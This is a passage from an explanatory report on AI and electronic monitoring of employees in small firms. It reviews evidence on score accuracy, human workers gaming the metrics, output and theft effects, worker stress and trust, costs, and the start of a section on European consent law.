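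The same study found slightly worse scores when children looked away from the camera. This could matter for autistic workers, many of whom make less eye contact, but that is an inference from a small effect in children. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts a 2019 evaluation by NIST, the American standards agency, which found that false positives in face recognition differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. Face recognition has changed much since then, but owners who use it for attendance should still check whether it confuses some staff more than others, because a false match could credit one barista's hours to another.

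### What happens when workers learn the measure

Workers who know what the software counts can raise their scores without doing more work. GAO reports that some workers jiggle a mouse to reach arbitrary targets, and devices are sold that move it for them. If Joanne nudged her mouse every minute during a work call, the software would count the call as active time and her score would be more accurate. But it would record the same activity if she nudged the mouse while she wasn't working.

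Software that reads the screen is harder to fool with a mouse mover, but a worker can still leave a spreadsheet open to look busy. Scores from video can also be easy to manipulate. The California committee describes hiring software that gave applicants higher scores when they wore glasses or had more books on the shelf behind them. One journalist got high scores by reading out an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. These were recruitment tools, but a system that rates staff on their manner could have similar weaknesses.

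Customers can get worse service when workers are scored on speed. A waiter scored on how quickly tables turn over has a reason to avoid a family with a toddler, and a cashier timed at the till has a reason not to help an elderly customer find their card. A cashier who does help gets a worse score, and the owner may conclude that the shop needs more cashiers like the one who didn't.

It is hard to measure how common such behaviour is. Fortune (2023) reported a survey of 1,000 American workers by the software company Visier, in which 43% said they spent more than ten hours a week on "productivity theater", or looking busy. Human Resources Director's *Fake productivity costing employers 7 full work weeks a year* (July 2026) covered a report attributing fake productivity to workplace cultures that reward visibility. People pretended to be busy long before monitoring software existed, so these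 figures don't show how much of the pretence the software causes.

### Compared with a human supervisor

The realistic alternative to a flawed score is the owner's judgement, which is also flawed. Owners have favourites, remember last week better than last month, and see only the part of a shift when they are in the shop. People also missed a third of the safety violations in Kim and colleagues' photos. In Perrault and colleagues' study, individual raters mostly agreed with the majority of the others on only 76–92% of pictures.

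Software at least applies the same rule to everybody, and 60% of the managers in the OECD survey thought their tools had improved their decisions. American managers commonly believed the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Of the managers using the tools, 27% said they couldn't follow the logic behind the software's decisions or recommendations. These are opinions, often about tools without AI, and none come from the smallest firms.

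Software applies the same rule every day, which helps only if the rule is right. If it can't detect phone calls, it will treat Joanne unfairly every day, while a biased owner may do so only on a bad day. The owner and the software make different mistakes, so each could in principle correct the other, but only if the owner looks at separate evidence. Three of GAO's interviewees said some employers believe the tools don't make mistakes, and an owner who believes that will just approve whatever the software reports. The human check that the law sometimes requires then adds no accuracy.

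### How an owner can check the scores

The owner of a small business can test the software in an afternoon, preferably before using it to judge anyone. In Ben's shop, the owner could pick 50 flagged minutes and 50 unflagged ones at random, mix them up and watch the clips without knowing which were flagged. For Joanne, who isn't on camera, the owner could compare the flagged minutes with the phone log and calendar and ask her about the rest, ideally within a day or two, while she still remembers.

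If 16 of the 50 flags sampled for Ben are right, the owner can estimate that 32% of all his flags are right. The sample is small, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 21% to 46%, but even 46% would be far too low to justify a warning based on a flag. The owner can also use the 32% to correct the software's figure for Ben's idle time. The software flagged 14% of his time, and 32% of 14% is about 4.5%, close to the 5% he was really idle. The unflagged clips show whether the software also misses much idle time, in which case the corrected figure should be higher.

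The owner should repeat the test for each worker, because a system that works for Ben may fail for a colleague who has an accent or uses a wheelchair. The owner should also retest whenever the model, the wording of the question or the position of the camera changes. Checking the labels can't reveal work that the software never recorded, so the owner should ask each employee to list what they do in a normal week and mark the tasks that leave no trace on the computer or camera, such as Joanne's phone calls.

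## Whether monitoring raises output or reduces theft

An inaccurate score can still change how people work, because staff who know the owner is checking may steal less or try harder. The best evidence of this comes from studies of two fairly simple tools, a tracking device in Kenyan minibuses and a theft alert in American restaurants. The studies found large gains for the businesses. Across all kinds of work, though, the average effect of monitoring on performance is close to zero. The gains seem to depend on how workers were paid and whether they were hiding something costly to the business that the tool could detect.

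### Tracking drivers in Nairobi

Many people in Nairobi travel in privately owned minibuses called matatus. The owner usually hires a driver by the day and sets a target amount of fares to hand over. The driver keeps anything above the target and the owner pays for repairs, so a driver stuck in traffic gains by taking a bumpy shortcut even if it damages the minibus.

*Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 255 minibuses whose owners each had only one vehicle. The researchers put a tracker in every minibus and gave about half the owners an app that showed its location, hours, distance and safety violations for six months. Drivers in both groups knew about the tracker, so the trial tested what owners did with the data. The system used no AI and couldn't count passengers or fares.

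About 70% of the owners with the app checked it at least weekly. By the sixth month, their repair costs were $2 a day, or 46%, lower than other owners', according to an earlier version of the study, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021). Profit was almost 14% higher by the fourth month, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). The $125 device paid for itself in less than three months. Owners also spent less time supervising drivers, which used to mean phoning them and occasionally posting observers along the route.

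The gains arose because owners changed what they asked of their drivers. Once owners could see routes and hours, they could insist on fewer shortcuts and more time on the road. In return, they lowered the daily target by about 5%, which also gave drivers less reason to take risks, although this reduction wasn't statistically significant in the 2021 version. Kelley, in *Bad incentives put the brakes on firm growth*, attributes the higher profit mainly to lower repair costs, but the $2 a day saved on repairs is less than half of the $4.40 rise in daily profit in the fourth and fifth months. Drivers also hid about $1 less of their fares each day, because owners had a better idea of what a day's driving should bring in.

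It is less clear whether the drivers benefited. They worked about 10% longer, in a job that already took 14 hours a day. According to Kelley's early account, their hourly pay stayed the same, but UC Santa Cruz says they earned the same in total, which would mean about 9% less per hour. In the researchers' economic model, the value of the arrangement fell by $31 (about 7%) for the driver and rose by $41 for the owner.

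Yet 98% of drivers said they preferred driving with the device, mainly because the owner trusted them more. Before, drivers who looked after the vehicle had found it hard to prove that they did. In the 2021 version, the figure was 96%, but only 60% of drivers had replied, and nearly three quarters of those who did said their relationship with the owner hadn't changed. The researchers acknowledge that drivers may have told them what they wanted to hear.

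Monitoring did not make passengers safer. Drivers took fewer damaging shortcuts, but Kelley found no change in speeding or sharp braking, even though the app reported both. Speeding added little to owners' repair bills, so they probably had less reason to act on it. In a later trial with 203 minibuses, an incentive scheme for drivers cut speeding by 29%, but the improvement faded quickly (Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley, *Safer Driving for a Price*, 2026).

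### Theft alerts in American restaurants

A waiter can steal from a restaurant without taking any stock. In the "wagon wheel" scam, a customer pays cash for a cola and leaves. The waiter then uses the till to move that cola to the bill of a new table that has also ordered one, reprints the first bill without it, and keeps the difference. Waiters can also cancel an item after the customer has paid, or record it as free.

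*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied software called Restaurant Guard, which searched till records for six such tricks and sent managers a weekly report naming the suspects. The data covered 392 restaurants in five American chains between 2010 and 2012, long before today's AI models. Restaurants received the software at different times, depending on the vendor's installation schedule, so the researchers could compare the change in each restaurant with the change over the same weeks in those still waiting for it. The timing wasn't randomised, but early and late adopters had similar levels of theft beforehand.

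| Weekly figure per restaurant | Average in the data | Change with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Theft flagged by the software | $108 | −$24 |
| Total sales | $43,697 | +$2,975 |
| Drink sales | $8,879 | +$927 |
| Tips as a share of the bill | 14.8% | +0.3 points |

The rise in sales was worth more than 100 times the fall in flagged theft. The researchers think waiters who could no longer steal made up the money in tips by selling more and giving better service. The same employees changed their behaviour, so the restaurants didn't need to replace them.

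Some of the extra sales may be money that employees would previously have stolen. The software flagged only blatant cases, and managers believed the real losses were much larger. But less theft wouldn't explain why customers paying by card tipped a higher percentage. The reports may also have saved managers time that they then spent on service and food. The published version of *Cleaning House* adds that waiters may have felt more closely watched in general, or may have found the workplace fairer.

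The vendor that supplied the study's data introduced weekly rankings of waiters' productivity at the same time, which could also have raised sales. The researchers therefore looked at bartenders, who weren't ranked, and found similar improvements. They couldn't see whether staff stole more food or drink from the storeroom instead.

Honest waiters benefited from the change. By the table's figures, tips rose by about $580 a week per restaurant, or $37 for each of its 15 or 16 waiters and bartenders, before they shared them with other staff. This assumes that customers paying cash tipped as much as those paying by card. Staff with no record of suspected theft also worked 2.25 more hours a week on average. Those with such a record became more likely to leave, but they seldom left just after a report, which suggests that most quit rather than being fired. Most managers were reluctant to dismiss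 anyone, because training a replacement is expensive and they would have had to replace a large share of their staff. Many just let staff know that the software was there.

Restaurant Guard also avoided the problem with Ben's idle flags. Its designers let it miss most theft so that it would rarely flag an innocent waiter, which meant a manager could act on a flag with some confidence. The restaurants were the size of small businesses, but the chains directly owned nearly all of them and had chosen and paid for the system.

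### Higher output behind a curtain

Hiding workers from their managers can also raise output. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a Chinese mobile phone factory with 14,000 workers, where managers could see across the whole floor. He placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers. They found that their colleagues knew faster ways of doing the job but hid them from managers, because explaining an improvement took more effort than concealing it. One worker said that this way "everyone is happy: management sees what they want to see".

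For the experiment, Bernstein put curtains around two of 16 production lines for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so he could compare four curtained groups with 28 others. The curtained groups went from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while the others stayed at about 218. That is a gain of roughly 11%, or nearer 7% in his more detailed models, which adjust for differences between the lines. The night shift thought the curtain was for the day shift, and its output rose as well, so the workers weren't simply responding to being part of a study.

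Workers gave three reasons for the improvement and considered them about equally important. They could adjust the line when a part or tool failed, try out new ideas before having to justify them, and avoid interruptions from outside. None of this required AI. The curtain kept managers from seeing how people worked, but it didn't end monitoring, because the factory's computers still recorded each line's output every hour.

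Software that reads a worker's screen every minute gives the owner the kind of view that the curtain blocked. Joanne may have found a quicker way to check references that looks odd in a screenshot, and she might drop it if she had to explain it each time. AI may also give workers a new reason to hide what they know. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), a preliminary draft, reports a large online survey experiment in which American workers held back expertise when they learned that surveillance data could train AI to replicate it.

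### Why the average effect is close to zero

Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, reviewed the research in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024) and concluded that monitoring's overall effect on performance "appears neutral", in line with the near-zero average in pooled studies. He suggests that opposing effects may cancel out. He told Scientific American (*Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*) that monitoring "isn't going to matter as much as employers assume", because workers may improve briefly and then return to their routines.

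The average effect of monitoring can be near zero even if a few firms gain a lot. If monitoring raised output by 10% in one firm and lowered it by 1% in each of nine others, the average effect would be a gain of 0.1%. The first firm would be right to keep its software, even though the other nine would produce more without monitoring.

The minibuses and restaurants had a lot in common with that one firm. Workers in both could gain at the owner's expense, and the tool detected a specific act, such as leaving the licensed route or moving a cola to another bill. Workers could also earn the money back honestly through more hours or more tips. Pierce and colleagues think their result probably depends on tipping. Joanne has a fixed wage and no obvious way to cheat the lettings agency, so the agency may gain nothing if her software records less time on Facebook.

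This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody seems to have tested it by putting the same tool into both kinds of workplace. It does explain why the effect grew in the restaurants, despite König's point that workers get used to monitoring. The reduction in flagged theft rose from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, although not every restaurant had been using the software that long. Waiters may get used to a camera that has no consequences, but in these restaurants the manager received a new list of names every week.

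Call centre work is also fairly uniform and easy to measure. *The Invisible Eye?*, an older study, found that call quality was better when electronic assessments were closer together. Managers may have assessed some staff more often for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

When a tool measures only part of a job, problems can appear in other parts. Truck drivers broke the rules on working hours less often after the United States required them to log their hours electronically, according to *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*. But Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which monitored truck drivers were more likely to crash. A driver who can no longer hide an extra hour may well drive faster to finish on time.

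### What recent trials add

The most useful recent trial for office work involved 434 remote workers on the freelance platform Upwork. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, randomly varied whether the workers remained under digital surveillance and whether anyone explained the decision to them. On average, surveillance had no significant effect on performance, but workers produced less when no one explained why it was kept or removed.

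The best workers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they could turn the software off and nobody told them why. Scientific American takes this as a sign that the software had some benefit. But productivity didn't fall when strong performers heard that they had earned this freedom through good work, so the lack of an explanation seems more likely to have caused the drop than turning off the software. Lyons told UC San Diego that investing in managers is "probably a better use of resources than investing in monitoring technology". For a small firm, that would mean the owner learning to manage better, which takes time but doesn't require a software licence.

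Averages can also hide differences between individuals. *Is IT That You Can’t Learn, Or You Won’t Learn?* (Lu, Bellos and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of monitoring on salespeople varied with how good they were at the job, as George Mason University's *Are salespeople more effective when they’re being monitored?* (2025) explains. An owner with two salespeople could therefore see one improve and the other get worse, and learn little about how a third would respond.

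Researchers have also begun to test AI itself. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* describes a large randomised experiment with an "AI supervisor" that collects data on sales workers and gives them feedback. The system is closer to coaching than to the dashboards sold to small firms, because workers get the information themselves and can use it straight away. None of the trials described here tested an AI model that scores a small firm's staff for the owner.

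### The sums for an eight-person firm

The eight office staff in the earlier cost comparison earn a total of $20,160 a month, and their WorkTime subscription costs $56. If the owner also spends 20 minutes a day (seven hours a month) reading reports and talking to staff about them, that time costs $105 at the staff's wage of $15 an hour.

Monitoring may also cause employees to leave. Kelley and colleagues estimated that replacing a driver cost a minibus owner the equivalent of 51 days' profit, which helps explain why only 26 drivers and owners stopped working together during the trial. For the office, if a new employee works at half speed for two months and takes up 20 hours of the owner's time, replacing someone costs $2,820. If monitoring causes one extra departure a year, that is $235 a month.

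| Monthly cost | Amount | Running total as a share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $56 | 0.3% |
| Owner's time | $105 | 0.8% |
| One extra departure a year | $235 | 2.0% |

To break even, the software would have to raise the value of the staff's work by 0.8% if nobody leaves and by 2% if one person a year does. The Upwork trial and König's review give the owner no good reason to expect either gain. A cheaper model hardly changes this, because the subscription is the smallest of the three costs.

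A café has a better case, but fewer thefts alone may not pay for the software. Pierce and colleagues measured a drop in theft of $24 a week, or $104 a month, in restaurants with about twice as many staff. The café's subscription and the owner's time cost $161 a month, so it needs extra sales as well. If it sells $10,000 a week and keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar, a 1% rise in sales is worth $260 a month. That would cover the $161, but not the $396 total if an employee leaves. A 2% rise would cover both, and sales in the restaurants rose 7%. The café's rise would probably be smaller than that if the owner already works beside the till and can see who cancels a bill.

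The owner also has little chance of detecting a 2% rise in total sales. If weekly sales normally vary by about 10%, a comparison of the eight weeks before and after would typically be off by five percentage points by chance. Changes in cancelled bills, missing stock and repair costs are easier to detect, because a tool aimed at them should change them by much more than 2%. An owner who records them for two months before buying a tool will also learn whether the losses are large enough to justify monitoring.

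## What monitoring does to workers' health, trust and willingness to stay

Monitored workers are, on average, slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied with their jobs than other workers. How an employer monitors staff seems to affect their attitudes more than whether it monitors them at all. Staff respond better to monitoring when they know what the software records and have some control over it, and worse when it is intrusive. Most of the evidence comes from call centres and laboratories, not small firms, and much of it predates today's AI.

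### How large the average effects are

The best overall figures come from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), which is a draft, pooled 73 samples totalling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples, with 2,815 to 9,497 people per outcome. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

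| Outcome | Correlation in Ravid and colleagues' draft | Correlation in Siegel and colleagues | Monitored workers in the higher half, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 | 54 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 | 46 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 | 50 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or taking supplies | – | 0.09 | 54 |

The last column converts Siegel and colleagues' correlations into numbers of workers. If employers monitor half of all workers and stress follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means that about 54 of every 100 monitored workers are in the more stressed half of the workforce, compared with 46 of every 100 unmonitored workers. If monitoring were unrelated to stress, both figures would be 50. The draft's higher correlation of 0.19 would mean 58 of every 100 monitored workers. Even if monitoring caused the whole difference between 46 and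 54, introducing it at Joanne's nine-person lettings agency would, on average, move less than one person into the more stressed half.

Most of the studies measured stress with questionnaires about pressure, exhaustion or burnout, though a few measured pulse rates. Neither team pooled figures on injuries, sick days or resignations. Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects can do serious harm because people may work under monitoring for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but workers might also get used to monitoring. König calls for more studies that follow workers over time, which could settle the question.

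The link between monitoring and stress also depends on the setting. The correlation was 0.16 in 21 samples from real workplaces and zero in 13 laboratory samples. Laboratory tasks can be very unlike a job. In one study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper planes. Few people would worry much about a bad score on such tasks, so the laboratory studies probably understate the stress of monitoring at work.

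However, researchers can most easily choose at random whom to monitor in a laboratory, and random assignment is the best way to establish cause. Only three of Siegel and colleagues' workplace studies were experiments, so most of the evidence linking monitoring to stress comes from studies that can't rule out other explanations.

### Which kinds of monitoring are worse

Ravid and colleagues also pooled studies that compared one kind of monitoring with another. They counted monitoring as more invasive if it collected more kinds of data, singled out individuals or gave workers less control.

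| Feature of the monitoring | Outcome | Correlation | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| More openness | Job satisfaction | 0.38 | 4 |
| More openness | Feeling supported | 0.37 | 5 |
| More control for the worker | Sense of fairness | 0.26 | 7 |
| More invasive | Sense of autonomy | −0.22 | 5 |
| More invasive | Performance | −0.22 | 6 |

Most of these correlations are larger than those for monitoring in general, though they come from few samples. An owner can act on them without spending anything. The owner of the lettings agency could tell Joanne exactly what the software records and let her pause it when she opens a message from her doctor.

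Secret monitoring is harder to study than the table suggests. Joanne can't resent software she doesn't know about, so hidden monitoring may seem harmless to the owner until Joanne discovers it. Ravid and colleagues found only two studies of how openness about monitoring relates to stress, too few to pool. Openness may therefore make her happier with her job without reducing her stress.

Continuous data collection seems to worsen workers' attitudes, but there is little sign that it adds more stress than other monitoring. The correlation with attitudes was −0.22 for continuous collection and zero for other monitoring, although these figures are too uncertain to prove a difference. The correlation with stress was 0.18 for continuous collection and 0.21 for other monitoring. The comparison is also somewhat unclear because recordings that an employer stores and watches later counted as non-continuous,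 so a shop camera that runs all day could fall into either group.

California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026) recommends a ban on continuous monitoring, on the grounds that non-stop tracking is strongly linked to poor mental health. But Ravid and colleagues' figures for stress don't support singling out continuous monitoring. Privacy may be a better reason for such a ban.

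The employer's stated reason also makes some difference. Monitoring for safety or record-keeping had a correlation of 0.20 with how well people did their tasks, compared with 0.08 for monitoring to judge performance and −0.05 when the employer gave no reason. The 0.20 figure comes from only four samples and could be due to chance. Workers' attitudes were also worse when the purpose was to judge them than when it was safety or record-keeping. The correlation with stress was about the same whatever the reason, between 0.15 and 0.19.

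If an owner installs a camera to watch for shoplifters and then uses it to judge the cashier, the cashier may well not believe the owner's next explanation.

### Feedback and punishment

Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was more strongly associated with stress and lower job satisfaction when the system gave workers feedback. The correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without it. For job satisfaction, it was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without. An owner might at first conclude that it is kinder to keep the scores from staff.

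But all 11 stress samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces. The difference in stress may therefore largely reflect the setting rather than the feedback. The same is true of job satisfaction, since all five samples without feedback came from laboratories and both with feedback came from workplaces. Satisfaction was also lower in samples with performance targets, but there were only two of these.

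Siegel and colleagues suggest another explanation, that feedback from these systems may not be useful. Seeing how much work she has done doesn't teach a worker how to do it better. Joanne can infer from her score of 62.5% that the owner may be unhappy with her, but she can't raise the score by getting better at finding tenants.

How managers use the data probably matters more than whether workers see it. In a study of supervisors and their subordinates, *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust -- and Puts Managers in a Bind*, Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024) found that employees performed worse and broke more rules when supervisors used monitoring for control. Monitoring purely for training or development might be less stressful, but none of the studies that Ravid and colleagues pooled had measured stress in that case.

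### Why watched workers may break more rules

Surprisingly, monitoring correlates with the counterproductive behaviour that employers often use it to prevent. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) propose an explanation in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*. People behave well partly because they fear punishment and partly because they feel responsible for what they do. Monitoring increases the fear but may weaken the sense of responsibility, because workers come to think that policing their conduct is the watcher's job.

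The researchers first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. But employers may have introduced monitoring because staff were already doing these things. The researchers therefore gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those in the monitored half were more likely to cheat and more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour.

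In *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*, Mellor (2022) reported this for Fortune as a Harvard study, but the lead researcher works at the University of Wyoming and the *Harvard Business Review* only published the article. The headline also warned employers about slacking and stealing, which come from the survey, while the experiment tested only cheating on a task. The article doesn't say how much more often monitored people cheated.

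The finding is compatible with the fall in theft at the American restaurants that used till-monitoring software. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a specific act when the employer responds to it quickly. A waiter who knows that the software detects moved colas has good reason to stop moving them. But no software detects a waiter who leaves a colleague's table waiting, so the owner has to rely on the waiter's conscience for that.

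Fair treatment reduced the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash reward they had been promised. Monitored people who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. The owner of a small firm can do much the same fairly easily by paying overtime on time and speaking politely to staff.

### Being judged by software or by a person

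When a business monitors workers with AI, software judges them instead of a person, or at least seems to. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments that tested whether people mind surveillance by software more than surveillance by a person.

| Experiment | People | What they did | Reaction to software, compared with a person |
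|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | Recalled being monitored by each | Less autonomy, more criticism and resistance |
| 2 | 157 | Thought up theme park ideas | More criticism, worse performance |
| 3 | 117 | Did a similar task under stricter conditions | Less autonomy, more criticism, worse performance |
| 4 | 814 | Imagined working in a call centre | Less autonomy, more intention to resist |

In the second experiment, students worked in groups on Zoom for three minutes. They then received a message saying that they weren't producing enough ideas, and went on to a second task alone. The message came from a research assistant for some groups and, for others, from an account called "AI Technology Feed" that the researchers had set up for the study. The students' reactions therefore depended on what they believed about the watcher, not on how well an AI model judged their ideas.

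In the second experiment, only the students with a human watcher had met that person beforehand. The third experiment removed this and some other differences between the groups. The screen showed either an assistant's name or the AI label for the whole session, without video, and participants again performed worse under the supposed AI.

Schlund and Zitek think people dislike AI surveillance because they expect software to ignore their circumstances but expect other people to understand them, often too optimistically. One student who took exams under AI surveillance said she tried "to become like a mannequin" so that the software wouldn't misread her movements. An employee thinking about a difficult invoice might likewise keep moving the mouse to avoid looking idle.

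An earlier study, *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021), found almost the opposite. In its five experiments, people accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they expected less judgement from it. Both findings can be right. Software spares a worker the embarrassment of a human observer if only she sees the result, but she may want someone who can take her circumstances into account if the result counts towards an evaluation.

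In their fourth experiment, Schlund and Zitek found that the software had smaller effects on autonomy and resistance when they described its purpose as helping workers develop. Joanne might therefore welcome a daily AI summary that only she could read, but the same summary would feel like an inspection if it went to the owner.

Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025), in *Who's watching you?*, gave 886 people imaginary workplace scenarios to study how reactions to monitoring depend on who can see the data. When managers had access, people felt a greater invasion of privacy, worried more about being evaluated and were less accepting of the monitoring, according to *Article published* (2025), a summary by the researchers' university, FAU. Wolff and colleagues report that other features of the social setting had little influence. In a small firm, the manager with access is usually the owner.

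Distrust can also arise when no manager is present. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) conducted three rounds of surveys with European crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for clients they rarely meet. Algorithmic surveillance was associated with less trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more worry about privacy. The link was stronger when workers felt that the software took their behaviour out of context. A business owner can supply that context, but needs to ask the worker about their day before acting on the software's score.

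### Large surveys and the problem of cause

The largest estimates for ordinary workplaces come from De Micheli and colleagues, who used the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey to compare workers under algorithmic management with other workers in the same country, sector and occupation. They also controlled for age, sex, education, migrant background, firm size, type of contract and part-time work.

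| What workers reported | Share of all workers (%) | Difference under algorithmic management (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 23.9 | +6.2 |
| Work is bad for their health | 26.9 | +4.8 |
| Able to take an hour off | 67.7 | −6.3 |
| Good work-life balance | 84.1 | −2.4 |
| Enough rest between workdays | 82.6 | −2.3 |
| Autonomy at work | 49.6 | −2.0 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for autonomy. The first row means that roughly 27 of every 100 exposed workers were stressed, compared with 21 of every 100 similar workers. But workers counted as exposed even if a computer program only set their hours or assigned their tasks, so the figures don't isolate monitoring. They also cover programs without AI.

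In firms with a formal procedure for challenging the software's decisions, exposed workers were as able to take an hour off as unexposed workers, but the differences in stress and health didn't change noticeably. Firms with such procedures may also be better employers in other ways. Few firms with eight employees have formal procedures for anything, though their staff can usually ask the owner directly.

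American figures show a wider gap. A California Labor Lab brief, citing the American Psychological Association, reports that 56% of electronically monitored workers feel stressed at work, compared with 40% of others. The comparison doesn't appear to adjust for differences between the two groups' jobs. The same brief cites a 2024 national survey by Hertel-Fernandez, which found that more than two-thirds of American workers experienced some electronic monitoring and that Black and Hispanic workers experienced more of it than white workers. If Black and Hispanic workers also tend to have more stressful jobs, part of the 16-point gap may come from those jobs.

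A simple example shows how large a gap can arise without any effect of monitoring. Suppose 40% of workers in rushed workplaces and 20% in calm ones are stressed, whether or not anyone monitors them. Employers monitor 80 out of 100 workers in the rushed workplaces and 20 out of 100 in the calm ones:

- monitored: 32 + 4 = 36 stressed workers out of 100
- unmonitored: 8 + 16 = 24 stressed workers out of 100

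Monitored workers could easily be 12 points more stressed even if the monitoring had no effect, because simple, repetitive jobs are the easiest to monitor and can be stressful anyway. De Micheli and colleagues compare workers within occupations, which removes part of the problem. But two cafés in the same town can put very different pressure on their waiters, and the survey can't fully account for that.

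Tension at work can also lead to monitoring, as when an owner buys the software after a quarrel or a theft. Employers may introduce monitoring together with performance pay or stricter targets, which makes it hard to tell whether the monitoring upset the staff. Surveys of current employees leave out anyone who quit because of the monitoring, which would make it look less harmful than it is.

De Micheli and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one point in time can hardly establish cause, but they still use the estimates to predict what would happen if exposure rose from 42.3% to 55.5% of EU workers. Even if software caused the entire 6.2-point difference, that increase would raise the share of stressed workers by only about 0.8 points (0.132 × 6.2).

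### When workers value the record

Some workers find monitoring records useful. Johnathan Williams, a manager at a Love's truck stop in Wyoming, is monitored and helps to monitor others. He told Cowboy State Daily that monitoring gives him a sense of security, because if the time clock fails to record his arrival, he can point to other evidence that he was at work (*Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires*, 2022). But he has also seen employees respond to heavy-handed monitoring with passive-aggressive behaviour that is hard to catch.

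Love's is a large chain, but a small firm's camera could protect a worker too. If the owner of the sandwich shop accused Ben of leaving early, the footage might clear him. But he would need access to the recordings, which the owner controls. The minibus drivers in Nairobi had a similar reason to like their trackers, which let them prove that they looked after the vehicle.

Monitoring and related technology can also make work physically safer. In four case studies, including delivery work in Italy and car manufacturing in Germany, De Micheli and colleagues found that the systems could reduce physical strain, but people in all four cases reported more mental stress and a heavier workload. In the Italian case, drivers received instructions from an app instead of a supervisor and were less sure how their performance was judged.

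The team also interviewed representatives of five organisations, including a union federation, a managers' association and a technology company. Some mentioned devices that track posture, which might prevent injuries, and devices said to detect "micro-stress". A back sensor that warns a worker when she lifts badly could well be worth having, but if her employer also receives the warnings and counts them against her, she has a reason to take it off.

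Interviewees also said that monitoring was reducing informal contact between colleagues. Software that labels a ten-minute chat by the kettle as idle time gives workers a reason to stay at their desks. This could matter a great deal in a small team, where people may learn from such chats that a colleague needs help.

### Whether staff leave

There is less evidence on resignations than on stress, but some studies measure workers' attachment to their employer. *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary by Ethical Systems, cites a study in which close monitoring through cameras, data entry and recorded calls was associated with lower job satisfaction and weaker attachment. In Ravid and colleagues' draft, the correlation between monitoring and commitment was −0.10, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while the correlation between openness about monitoring and commitment was 0.29. Commitment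 is only a rough guide to who will leave, because an unhappy worker may stay if there are no other jobs nearby.

In the American restaurant study, the staff who became more likely to leave were those with a record of suspected theft, which doesn't suggest that monitoring causes widespread departures. Owners may welcome those departures, but software that wrongly flags good workers could drive them out instead.

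Even a modest rise in resignations would add to the cost of monitoring an eight-person office. If each employee has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year and monitoring raises it to 12%, the firm would lose an extra 0.16 employees a year on average, or about one every six years. At $2,820 per replacement, that comes to about $38 a month, which is less than the $56 software subscription. For the firm to lose one extra employee every year, monitoring would have to more than double the rate at which people leave. The research doesn't show which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

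### When the watcher is the owner

Very little of this research measures how monitoring affects workers who know the person monitoring them well. Siegel and colleagues note that most of their studies took place in call centres or laboratories, and that half date from 2009 or earlier. De Micheli and colleagues controlled for firm size, which makes their comparison fairer but doesn't show whether the difference in stress is larger or smaller in micro firms. The Nairobi trial involved very small businesses, and most drivers who answered the question said their relationship with the owner hadn't changed.

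The findings on fairness and context suggest that a good relationship with the owner could soften the effects of monitoring. Joanne can explain a bad score over lunch, and may find it easier to accept monitoring from someone who has treated her decently for years.

A close relationship can also make monitoring hurt more. Joanne has coffee with the agency's owner, who chose to monitor her, and she may reasonably take the software as a sign that the owner no longer trusts her. In a large company, she could blame a distant head office instead. She also can't move to another department to get away from the owner, as she might to get away from a bad manager in a bigger firm.

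The owner will find it hard to tell which of these is happening. With nine staff, ordinary changes in work and family life would hide a difference as small as the average in the meta-analyses. A survey won't help much, because the owner would probably recognise everyone's answers. Joanne might say she doesn't mind the software because the owner is the one asking.

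## Limits under European and British law

Data protection regulators in Europe rarely accept an employee's consent to monitoring, because the employer is the one asking for it. The owner of a sandwich shop with eight employees, for example, might want AI to score them from the camera above the counter on how fast they serve and how long they stand idle. The owner can't settle the matter by having all eight sign a consent form.

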